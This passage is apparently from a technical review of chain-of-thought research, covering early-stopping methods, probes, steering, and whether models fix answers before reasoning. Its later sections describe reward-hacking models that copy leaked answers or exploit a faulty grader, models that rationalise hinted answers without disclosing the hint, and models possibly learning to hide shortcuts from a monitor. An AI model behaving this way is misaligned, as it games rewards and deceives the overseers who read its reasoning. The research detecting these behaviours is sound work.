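| Task | Saving with hindsight, no loss | Probe, cautious threshold | Probe, saving close to hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | about 73% | 42% saved, 2.0 points lost | 73% saved, 9.0 points lost |
| Numeric | about 54% | 25% saved, 1.3 points lost | 52% saved, 19.2 points lost |

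The main result holds up, though the losses on numeric problems come in steps of 1.28 points, which suggests that the test set had only 78 problems and that the loss was a single problem. On multiple choice, stopping at random lost 4.5 points for a similar saving, so the probe had learned something useful. But at a loss of about two points or less, the probe achieved only around half the saving possible with hindsight.

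Beyond that, accuracy falls steeply. Datta and colleagues write that saving 1,000 tokens on numeric questions lowers accuracy by roughly 4%, but their detailed results show a loss of 7.7 points when 861 tokens are saved and 19.2 points when 1,048 are saved. With a probe trained only on numeric questions, the loss was smaller, at 9.0 points for 1,064 tokens saved.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the performance and saved 50% of the tokens. Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. The words "up to" could explain the higher figure for MMLU, but not the lower one for GPQA.

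They also scored the probe's prediction, so the model never had to answer from its unfinished trace. This shows that the activations already contained enough information to pick an option. Using the probe's prediction avoids the problems of forcing an answer, but it works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

Scalena and colleagues had the model itself answer when it was stopped. They claim in their abstract to save up to 55% of the trace with negligible impact on performance, but give up to 35% in their conclusion. One source of the 55% figure is gemma-4-26B-A4B on MATH-500, where the probe triggered before the commitment boundary in 16% of traces and missed it in 25%. Because the 55% figure measures where the probe would stop, the accuracy tests are needed to interpret it.

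In those tests, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final answer" prediction kept 89% of its full-trace accuracy on MATH-500 and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe transferred less well to the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved. Still, it beat fixed-fraction cuts on every benchmark. On MATH-500, those cuts lowered accuracy from 80% to as low as 57%. The savings might be larger on an ordinary mix of problems, because the researchers excluded those that the model could solve without reasoning.

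### How DEER decides to stop

DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, needs no trained probe. It relies on the model's confidence in a trial answer:

1. The model reasons as usual until it produces a word that often marks a change of approach, such as "Wait".
2. DEER replaces that word with an answer cue, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. DEER takes the probability of the most probable token at each position in the trial answer and averages these probabilities.
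4. If the average is above a threshold, DEER closes the thinking block and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues from the original word.

For a trial answer of n tokens, the confidence is

C = (1/n) × Σ max p(aₜ)

where max p(aₜ) is the highest probability that the model gives to any token at position t. Suppose the trial answer is 408, written as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The confidence is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.97 would stop the trace and a threshold of 0.995 would let it continue.

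In the original tests on four distilled models, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Much of that gain may come from a length limit. On GPQA-Diamond, DEER raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy from 48.5% to 59.1%, and traces without early stopping averaged 4,293 tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran the same model on the same benchmark in *CALM*. Without early stopping, it scored 63.8% with traces averaging 6,101 tokens, and DEER raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. If a tighter limit in the original tests cut off many traces before they reached an answer, stopping earlier would have raised accuracy just by making the model give an answer.

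Confidence also works less well in some models. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. DEER therefore also requires these models to produce the end-of-thinking marker themselves after the trial answer. On MATH-500, stopping on the marker alone gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone.

### Stopping when answers agree

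Another approach is to stop once several forced answers in a row are the same. Liu and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Stopping at the first point where consecutive answers agreed lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, from 56.4% when the model continued to the end to 46.0%.

Once four consecutive answers match, their own method, CALM, prevents the model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm", but lets it finish by itself. The table gives results for the same model, averaged over five benchmarks. Dynasor checks for agreement at fixed token intervals, while the method by Min and colleagues considers agreement only after a detector finds that the reasoning has become repetitive.

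| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 64.6% | |
| Liu and Wang's agreement rule | 36.1% | 83% |
| Dynasor | 57.4% | 33% |
| Min and colleagues | 63.0% | 24% |
| DEER | 64.5% | 19% |
| CALM | 65.7% | 25% |

CALM's result partly supports the surplus view, since the model could do without some of its rechecking. But in the OlympiadBench test, blocking those words saved only 19.9% of the tokens after the first agreement. The model still wrote the rest, and its accuracy recovered from 46.0% to about the level of complete traces.

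A badly chosen stopping rule might explain the losses, so *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* tested 3,520 rules. They differed in how many recent answers they considered (1 to 30), what share had to agree (60%, 80% or 100%), how often they forced an answer, and how early they could stop the model. It applied every rule to the same stored traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

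The researchers set three acceptance standards in advance, each with a maximum accuracy loss and a minimum token saving. A stopping rule also had to save tokens in at least 70% or 80% of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. The study is preregistered only in the sense that they fixed the protocol in their own repository before the evaluation.

| Maximum loss allowed | Minimum saving required | Smallest loss by any agreement rule saving that much | DEER |
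|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28% saved |
| 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 points lost, 30% saved |
| 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 32% saved |

DEER met all three standards, while none of the agreement rules met any. DEER also met them on held-out problems and on two models that were not used to choose its thresholds.

None of the 3,520 agreement rules passed, but the result gives each benchmark equal weight, and two of the three contributed only six and eight problems per seed to the selection set. When the researchers weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, close to the required 10%. Still, none of the 478 rules that had met the strictest standard on the training problems passed on the selection set, and DEER saved about three times as much for a smaller loss.

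DEER also checks at different places, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. Using confidence at the agreement rules' checkpoints raised the best saving within the one-point limit from 0.2% to 13.9%. Using agreement at DEER's checkpoints raised it only to 3.9%. Most of DEER's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from measuring confidence.

### Why repeated agreement is weak evidence

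Agreement between separate attempts at a problem can be good evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer and a 10% chance of reaching each of four wrong ones. Two independent attempts agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong one 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time.

Successive forced answers from one trace follow nearly the same text, so an error in the trace carries into every later cut until the model corrects it. In the extreme case, the second answer always repeats the first, and the two are still right only 60% of the time. Separate attempts can at least make different mistakes, though they aren't fully independent either. Scalena and colleagues found that different traces for a problem often pass through the same wrong guesses.

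The answer cue adds to the problem. In one of the traces from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, the model had to find a cosine whose value was −24/25. Its forced answer was 0 at the first 27 cuts, which covered nearly half the trace, but the full trace ended with the correct answer. Even a rule that required 24 matching answers would have stopped the model at 0. In another trace, the model had to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. Its forced answer was the letter D for more than two-thirds of the trace, although the question had no answer options.

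Two annotators examined 134 cases in which the forced answers matched but were wrong. They judged that the model had really settled on the wrong answer in only 24.6% of cases, that it had not yet converged in 56.7%, and that the answer was a product of the output format in 18.7%. All the cases came from one model on MATH-500 with an early cutoff, so the proportions may differ in other settings.

The researchers also forced answers from the same partial traces with two different cues. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third. Repeating one cue can therefore produce a stable answer that a different cue would not. Requiring two differently worded cues to agree might make a better rule, but the researchers haven't tested it.

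### Checks that find nothing

The mixed results make more sense if much of the later text is checking. When a check finds no mistake, the forced answer doesn't change, so the checking falls after the stable point and counts as surplus. When a check finds a mistake, the stable point moves to the correction, and the checking before it counts as necessary. Measuring surplus in hindsight therefore picks out the checks that found no mistake.

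The agreement rules give a rough idea of how often later checks change the answer. One rule stopped a trace after 12 matching answers and saved 32% of the tokens. It made 2,045 stops on traces that would have finished within the token limit. In 89% of these, the model would have kept its answer. In 155 cases (7.6%), it would have replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Stopping early therefore prevented far more corrections than errors, though some imbalance is expected because these models ended with the right answer on most problems.

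Cases where early stopping raises accuracy are evidence against the claim that later text does nothing. Yang and colleagues found AIME problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved only when they stopped it early. In these cases, as in the trace about Nala's voice, the later text had a harmful effect.

Other gains have little to do with the reasoning. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 16.5% on GPQA-Diamond with complete traces, below the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and Wang's agreement rule raised this to 27.8% with 93% fewer tokens. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer at the end of its full trace, so forcing even a guess improved the score.

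DEER is the best evidence that a practical rule can identify some surplus text in advance, though only a modest amount. In the preregistered comparison, it saved 28% of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it saved between 5% and 19% and lost up to one point of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, confidence in the trial answers rarely passed the threshold, and for three of the four models those answers used more tokens than stopping early saved.

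## What flat and late-rising curves imply about precommitment

A forced answer can stay the same over many cuts and still change later, which is why stopping rules lose correct answers. Even if it never changes, the model may not have fixed it in advance. Suppose a model writes ten sentences of reasoning and answers C, and it also answers C when forced to answer before the first sentence or after any later one. Three things could have produced this flat curve.

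A model that answers C when forced to answer early, and C again after its full reasoning, was precommitted only if the answer was already fixed, so that nothing it was going to write could have changed it. The model may instead have worked the question out from scratch and reached C again because C is correct. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a forum post, compares this to a strong mathematics student who knows an exam answer on sight but still writes out the derivation and gives the answer it leads to. Or the model may have used its reasoning to check the early answer, and would have changed it if it had found a mistake.

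### How often unrelated answers agree

Answers that are usually right will often agree even if neither influences the other. For example, a model might answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time without reasoning and 85% of the time with it. If the two answers are independent, both are right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of questions and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. If errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of the wrong pairs match, which adds 1.5 percentage points. The two answers therefore agree on 61% of questions.

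In general, for accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use essentially this formula to compare language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree at least 81% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if a single model is 90% accurate both with and without reasoning, its truncation curve starts at 81% or higher, even if it works out every answer from scratch when it reasons.

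Their measure of similarity corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the model in the example kept its answer on 80% of questions, the corrected figure would be (0.80 − 0.61)/0.39 = 0.49. The corrected figure could not exceed 0.62, because a 15-point gain in accuracy means at least 15% of the answers changed.

Agreement above the expected level still doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning. Suppose the model always gets the easy half of the questions right, and on the hard half it scores 40% without reasoning and 70% with it. The overall accuracies are still 70% and 85%, but independent answers now agree 67% of the time. If all the errors on each hard question fall on the same wrong option, they agree 73% of the time. Agreement rises because both answers depend on how hard the question is and which wrong option is most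 tempting.

The instruction-tuned models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested kept their first answer in 75% of cases. Given the accuracies on each test, the first and final answers would have agreed only about 45% of the time if they were independent. Reaching the correct answer independently both times therefore can't explain the flat curves unless the questions within each test varied a lot in difficulty or had tempting wrong options. Both are likely to some extent, so agreement alone can't show whether the models had committed to an answer before reasoning.

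### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked inside models for the answer they were about to give. It tested five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable.

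The probe uses the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. Its direction is the average activation on training questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average on those it went on to answer "no", computed from 500 training questions. The probe scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed in that direction. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer "yes" scores higher than one it went on to answer "no", and guessing gives 0.5.

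They also took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning, once with an ellipsis and once with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answer changed, ellipsis | Answer changed, contrary reasoning |
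|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports plausibility | +9.4 points | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |

The probe results are better evidence than agreement, because the probe also predicted many of the models' mistakes. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen model was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.67, or somewhat more if the model favoured one answer. The actual AUC was 0.988, so the activations evidently carried information about the answer this model was going to give, even when it was wrong.

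A predictable answer can still be open to change, though. On anachronisms, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly and removing the reasoning rarely mattered, yet contrary reasoning overturned at least half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly". This fits a tentative guess much better than a fixed answer. Contrary reasoning changed fewer answers about social acceptability, so those are a stronger case for precommitment.

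Like Scalena and colleagues' test with altered numbers, the experiment only shows what the model does with text that somebody else has changed. The model's own reasoning might hardly ever contain an objection to its guess, in which case the answer would be almost certain in practice, even though it could change.

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis can exaggerate how much a model's answers depend on that reasoning. The ellipsis changed 52% of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's correct answers about sports. But when Cox and colleagues gave this model examples without reasoning and asked for only an answer, it was wrong on only 22% of all the questions, so at most a quarter of its correct answers could have depended on the reasoning. The other changes probably came from the odd prompt, in which worked examples are followed by an answer with no reasoning.

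### Pushing the answer

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Dalton could decode carries from activations during addition, but changing the activations along the decoded directions did not reliably change the digits that depended on those carries. Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction in their own study affects the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model writes. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly and steered the model towards the wrong answer.

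Strong enough steering flipped the answer in over half of cases, partly because it damaged the model's ability to answer. As a control, the researchers added random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. These flipped up to about half the answers, as we would expect if the model were reduced to guessing yes or no. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random ones in every model and on every task. The margin was widest in the two largest models, which the random directions disturbed least.

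The steered traces went wrong in different ways. In one, the model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In others, the model invented support for the wrong answer. For example, a Gemma trace in the forum post described a bicycle kick (a football move) as a common goal in basketball. A language model classified 200 steered traces and found true premises with an unsupported conclusion in 40, invented support in 47, and false premises with an unsupported conclusion in 108. More than half were incoherent, which looks more like general damage to the reasoning than the effect of a belief. But the post reports only a handful of incoherent traces among 69 from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sports task, so the damage was not universal.

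Invented support suggests that the push towards an answer shaped the reasoning. Another possibility raised in the post is that steering corrupted the model's beliefs about the sports themselves, and the trace accurately reported those beliefs. According to the post, this is less likely because each implausible sentence needs its own false premise to make it plausible, and the model found a fitting one for many different sports.

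A more serious limitation is that steering continued through the final answer's tokens, so it could have favoured "yes" or "no" directly, without acting on anything that existed before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stopping the steering before the answer phrase. Until someone does so, the experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the early answer normally persists through the trace and produces the final one.

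The abstract of *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three model families. Steering made the models write reasoning for whichever option the researchers chose. Such reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step math, where truncation curves also tend to start low.

### What is still open for reinforcement-learned models

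Cox and colleagues repeated both tests on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than the instruction-tuned models' on the other tasks. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out most of their answers in the trace and depend less on what they represent beforehand.

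That may be right, but the steering result could also mean that the method failed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left gpt-oss-20b out of their own steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. They thought this design needs a different steering technique.

Probes were used to predict whether two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the trace and recovered by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

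At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. An unrelated steering vector of similar strength flipped none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, its trace mentioned the mismatch, then gave a justification for using the tool anyway, and ended with a call to set the volume to 100.

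One result suggests that the trace affected the decision. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases with thinking on and 29% with it off. If the decision had already been fixed and the reasoning had no effect on it, reasoning shouldn't have made the decision easier to change. Steering a long trace means steering more tokens, but the effect must still have built up through the text.

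These results show that a reasoning model can lean strongly toward an answer before it writes anything. They don't extend far, because the prompt often makes it plain whether any tool fits a request, and Qwen3-4B was trained by distillation from larger models. Nobody has yet used these methods to show that a model trained with reinforcement learning fixes its answer in advance on a problem that needs long reasoning.

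### A late rise doesn't make the text faithful

When forced answers match the final one only near the end of the trace, the model apparently needed its text to reach the answer, but the text may not explain that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether it does by adding misleading cues to questions from CSQA and GPQA. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain option, chosen at random. The other was a block of metadata with the option in an answer field.

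They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued option and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace gave the cue as a reason. Mentioning the cue without saying that it mattered didn't count. The table gives the faithfulness score, which is the share of switches where the trace gave the cue as a reason, adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

| Model | CSQA, metadata | CSQA, professor | GPQA, metadata | GPQA, professor |
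|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

If a cue settles the answer, the cued option should have a high probability from the start, so the researchers expected flat curves for traces that didn't cite the cue as a reason. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probability of the cued option instead rose along these traces, and the curves were similar for traces that did cite the cue. In QwQ-32B, the probability was high and mostly stable throughout, even when the trace cited the cue as a reason.

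In the flat QwQ-32B traces, the reasoning seems not to have changed the answer, but it still accurately stated the reason for that answer. Lanham and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

The training types differ less consistently than the curves suggest. The distilled models acknowledged the professor cue about as often as the reinforcement-learned models did, and the two groups differed greatly only on the metadata cue. Instruction-tuned models, whose curves are also usually flat, almost never acknowledged either cue. Models with flat curves can therefore have either the highest or the lowest acknowledgment rates in the table.

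Forced answers were a poor guide to what the smaller distilled models could do without reasoning, so the rising curves have a second possible explanation. The cue may have fixed the answer at the start, but the forced answers did not reveal it until the trace had nearly stated it. Under either explanation, someone reading a trace with a late rise would not have learned why the model chose that option.

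A late rise can even be a product of training, as in the trace of unexplained numbers from Yu and colleagues' rewarded model.

### A fixed tendency with an open answer

Something other than the answer may be settled in advance, such as whether the model will follow a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for two instruction-tuned models and for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. They used only traces that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace.

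The models' susceptibility to the hint was thus partly visible from the start. It could reflect a disposition to defer or just uncertainty about the question, since an uncertain model has more reason to take a hint. Probes trained to recover which option the hint had named worked well at the start of the trace, fell to near chance in the middle, and recovered towards the end. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could still use it even when the probes failed to detect it. Similarly, a low stretch in the middle of a truncation curve could mean that the forced answer fails to reflect information the model can still use.

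*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a clearer case of a settled policy. Its researchers trained models on mathematics problems with a faulty marking program that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. One resulting model gave negative numbers at every cut. If its forced answers to a problem were −3, −48 and −7, and its final answer was −22, an agreement curve would stay at zero until the end, even though the policy of answering with a negative number was in place from the beginning.

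### When an early rise reveals a shortcut

The same researchers turned this into a test for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Their measure, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), uses the average reward that the forced answers would earn instead of agreement, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. For mathematics, they sampled five answers at each cut.

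A model that earns the reward 90% of the time at every cut scores 0.9. A model whose success rate stays at zero for the first four-fifths of the trace, then rises in a straight line to 100%, scores 0.1. On a hard problem, a high score means the model needed much less of its reasoning than the problem should require.

In one loophole, the correct answer appeared at the front of the question, disguised as a problem number. The trained model worked through a plausible calculation, reached a wrong result, and then "corrected" it to match the number. When forced to answer at the start of its reasoning, it could already earn the reward. To confirm that it was copying, the researchers changed the problem number to a wrong answer, and the model failed.

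TRACE flagged a response if its score was above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. These flags were compared with the verdicts of a larger language model that read the full traces, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this kind of loophole, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, and the larger model reached about 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1.

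When the leaked answer had to be calculated, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to write out more of its work, so a reader could catch the shortcut more easily. The truncation test is therefore most useful for the simplest shortcuts, which leave the least evidence in the text.

A high score still doesn't prove cheating. The researchers warn that models can also answer multiple-choice questions early by guessing from the options, and that a habit of checking answers at length raises the score even when a model isn't cheating. Yu and colleagues' model barely used its trace on some puzzles, and it would score high on those too, though nobody had leaked the answers. If the untrained model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high. The researchers also expect that if developers penalised high scores during training, a model would learn to reveal the shortcut only at the end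 of its trace, so the curve would rise late instead of early.

Each shape therefore needs a further experiment before it supports a claim about precommitment.

| Shape of the curve | Explanations that fit | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High and flat | The answer was fixed; the model worked out the same answer again; it checked a guess and found no mistake | Subtract the agreement that the two accuracies predict. Substitute contrary reasoning, and steer the early answer but stop before the final one |
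| Low, with a late jump | The trace produced the answer; the answer was fixed but the cue could not extract it; the model copied the last line | Probe the activations, vary the cue, and delete sentences that state the answer |
| Gradual rise | Each step added support; individual traces jumped at different points; an unmentioned hint guided the reasoning | Plot traces one at a time. Remove the hint or point it at another option |
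| Early rise on a hard problem | The model used a shortcut; it can solve the problem without writing; it kept checking after it had the answer | Replace the suspected hint with a wrong one, and compare scores on clean problems before and after training |
| Dip in the middle, as in Dalton's addition problems | An unfinished calculation misled the forced answer; the model lost information that it had at the start | Probe for the final answer at the lowest point, and force answers there with several cues |
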